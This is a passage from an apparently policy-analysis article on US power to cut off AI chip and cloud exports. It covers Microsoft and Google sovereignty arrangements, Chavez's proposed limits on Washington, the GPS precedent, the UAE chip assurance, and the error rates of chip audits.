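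| Microsoft | European oversight, customer-held keys, a promise to challenge suspension orders, a copy of its code in Switzerland | Microsoft goes to court; if it loses, European partners can try to rebuild the service from the code |
| Google | Controls on its own cloud, clouds run by local partners, and a version with no outside connection | Google can close accounts on its own cloud; the disconnected version keeps running without updates |

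These arrangements would slow the order and make it harder to hide. When the International Criminal Court's prosecutor lost his email, Microsoft said the court had decided to disconnect him, but later corrected that statement as inaccurate, according to Chavez. If European employees had to close an account on instructions from Amazon's headquarters in Seattle, the ministry would probably learn the reason quickly and could ask a European court to intervene. Whatever the court decided, Amazon would still face US penalties for disobeying the order.

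Having a local partner run the cloud doesn't remove the exporter's power to cut it off either. In France, S3NS runs a cloud built on Google's technology, and Bleu runs one built on Microsoft's. Hogan Lovells' *The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* reports that France's cybersecurity agency has acknowledged that its certification has limits for French companies that depend on US technology in this way. US export law can also apply to American software after it has left the country, so the US government could try to stop the partner from receiving updates or passing the software on.

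Microsoft's code stored in Switzerland would be most useful in a long dispute, because European engineers would need time to learn how to run it and to find servers that Microsoft doesn't control. They would also have to fix its security faults themselves. The disconnected cloud is much better protection for a ministry that needs its systems back within days.

### Chavez's rules for Washington

Companies can't promise that their government will leave them alone, so Chavez proposes limits on the government itself. They would cover allies and trusted partners that keep to their own security commitments, and would focus on systems such as health care and critical infrastructure. Washington could cut off such a partner only under these rules:

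- The reason must be specific, such as evading sanctions, diverting technology to banned users, prohibited military use, a serious security breach or stealing model weights.
- The partner normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, and Washington says which legal power it is using.
- A full cutoff comes last, after milder steps such as slowing the service or handing it over under supervision.
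- AI systems that essential public services rely on keep running even during a cutoff.
- A restriction on a whole model or service takes the narrowest form that deals with the danger.

Chavez proposes first writing these terms into deals under the American AI Exports Program, which gives diplomatic and financial support to selected exports. Companies in those deals would have to offer exit plans and customer-held keys. Congress would later put the limits into law, because a law is much harder to undo than a programme.

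The June order to Anthropic would have broken several of these rules. It gave the company about 90 minutes, and it applied to every foreigner although the stated worry was military intelligence users in a few countries. But Chavez allows a faster procedure for true emergencies, and officials could have called the weakness in Fable 5 an emergency. His proposal would have restrained them only if someone else could reject that claim. Chavez recognizes this problem when he discusses surveillance, and says a law has to protect the people who apply its safeguards as well as the safeguards themselves.

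The rules leave a larger gap for Gulf hosts because they deal mainly with cutting off services that a partner already uses, while much of Washington's leverage over the UAE and Saudi Arabia comes from chips they haven't yet received. Leaving Humain's next licence application unanswered, for example, would not cut off any existing service. To protect a host that is still building, the rules would also need a deadline for licence decisions.

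Chavez thinks his rules could give the Commission grounds to accept American providers at level 3. Google and Microsoft, where he has held senior policy jobs, would benefit if it did. The Commission's text makes his view doubtful, because it requires a country to have no power to compel disruption, and a promise to use that power only rarely would not remove it.

### GPS and Galileo

The US has previously limited its own power to degrade a service. Under a practice called Selective Availability, it deliberately made the civilian signal of GPS, its satellite navigation system, less accurate. It ended the practice in 2000 and committed in 2007 to building future satellites without the capability.

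The 2007 decision was more convincing than the first because it concerned the equipment. A president can reverse a policy in a day, but restoring a function that the satellites lack requires building and launching new ones. A chip with no remote off switch, or a cloud that works without an outside connection, gives a host the same kind of assurance. An ordinary cloud service doesn't give that assurance, because the company that runs it can stop at any time.

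Washington made its strongest commitment on GPS after Europe had already begun building its own system, Galileo, and Europe carried on building it. Chavez concludes that a promise can influence European cloud projects now, while the largest investments are still plans. The comparison with GPS may understate how useful American promises are, because Europe could build its own satellites but most countries can't build a rival to Nvidia. Those countries have more reason to accept a good assurance, even if it comes late.

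### The "ironclad" promise to the UAE

The UAE has the closest thing to a US assurance of AI chip supply. After a joint working group met on 26 March 2026, the State Department repeated its commitment to "continued UAE access to U.S.-origin AI chips, with demonstrable security compliance", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). The National (2026) reported that the agreements on chips remained "ironclad". The UAE in turn repeated its pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in the US.

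The assurance addressed a concern raised in January, when the New Lines Institute (2026) complained that the partnership lacked long-term certainty about advanced chips. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* had promised a working group within 30 days of the May 2025 agreement, but according to Chavez, the group first met in spring 2026.

The "ironclad" promise has no legal force, and it left Washington room to change the terms for individual companies. Little more than three months later, the July rule gave G42 an exemption that ends automatically in April 2027 unless BIS acts. Letting it lapse wouldn't clearly break the promise, because American companies could still bring chips into the UAE. The condition about "demonstrable" compliance gives US officials further discretion, since the public doesn't know what G42 has to demonstrate or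 who decides whether it has.

The promise still has some value. Chavez points out that breaking a public, repeated commitment would hurt the exporter, because every other buyer would see it. That should discourage a cutoff over a minor issue, but it would matter much less to a president who wanted to show that he was angry.

### Would such promises help smugglers?

Some critics think the US has already limited its own options too much. In a 2025 opinion article quoted by The National (2025), Christopher Chivvis and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment argued that sending so many chips to the Gulf would be an error that is "difficult to reverse". A promise of continued supply would make reversal harder still. It could also help a dishonest host, who could use 30 days' notice to move racks to another site or copy a model's weights. Copying the weights over a network might take only two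 days.

An agreement could limit the exporter's power to cut off a partner by treating new benefits and existing services differently. If Washington suspected that a host was diverting chips, it could pause chip deliveries at once, and developers could hold back their newest models. Services already in use would continue during the notice period. Washington would give up little by allowing this, because it can't switch off installed chips anyway. The pause would delay an honest host's growth by a few weeks, but it would keep new chips and models from a host that was diverting them. It would need a time limit, because officials could otherwise use it as an indefinite cutoff.

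#### Tying supply to audits

Audits could serve both sides, since the host would keep its supply as long as it passed and Washington would learn where its chips are. G42 and its American partners have been developing a "common operating picture" for this purpose. The UAE Embassy says the system gives US partners "continuous, verifiable visibility" over American AI chips in the country. The embassy has an interest in making the system sound complete, and seeing a chip doesn't necessarily reveal who is using it.

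Audits are also sometimes wrong, which is a strong argument for giving the host time to reply. Suppose 10 of 100 hosts are diverting chips, and audits flag 90% of the diverters but also 5% of the honest hosts. On average, they would flag 9 diverters and 4.5 honest hosts, so about a third of the flagged hosts would be honest.

| Stage | Diverting hosts accused | Honest hosts accused | Honest share of the accused |
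|---|---|---|---|
| After one audit | 9 | 4.5 | 33% |
| After a second, independent audit of those accused | 8.1 | 0.2 | 3% |

If Washington cut off every host that failed one audit, a third of the hosts it cut off would be innocent. Requiring a second failed audit would nearly eliminate these wrongful cutoffs, but about one more diverter would escape. The notice period in Chavez's rules could allow time for the second audit. The second auditor would have to use different methods, though, or it might repeat the first auditor's mistake.

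The choice of auditor matters as much as the number of audits. If US officials alone decide who has passed, the assurance protects the host only if those officials are fair. The two governments could instead appoint the auditors jointly. Washington has accepted outside oversight before. After the New York Times revealed in 2006 that the Treasury was collecting European payment data from SWIFT, allied governments obtained European oversight of each request.

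The host would have to accept that a foreign government can see roughly how much computing it has and where. The Emirati armed forces, which can now import chips without a licence, could seriously object to this. Washington would have to stop using chip supplies to get things unrelated to chip security, such as the investment pledges that Commerce cited in July, because a data center auditor cannot check whether the UAE has invested enough in America.
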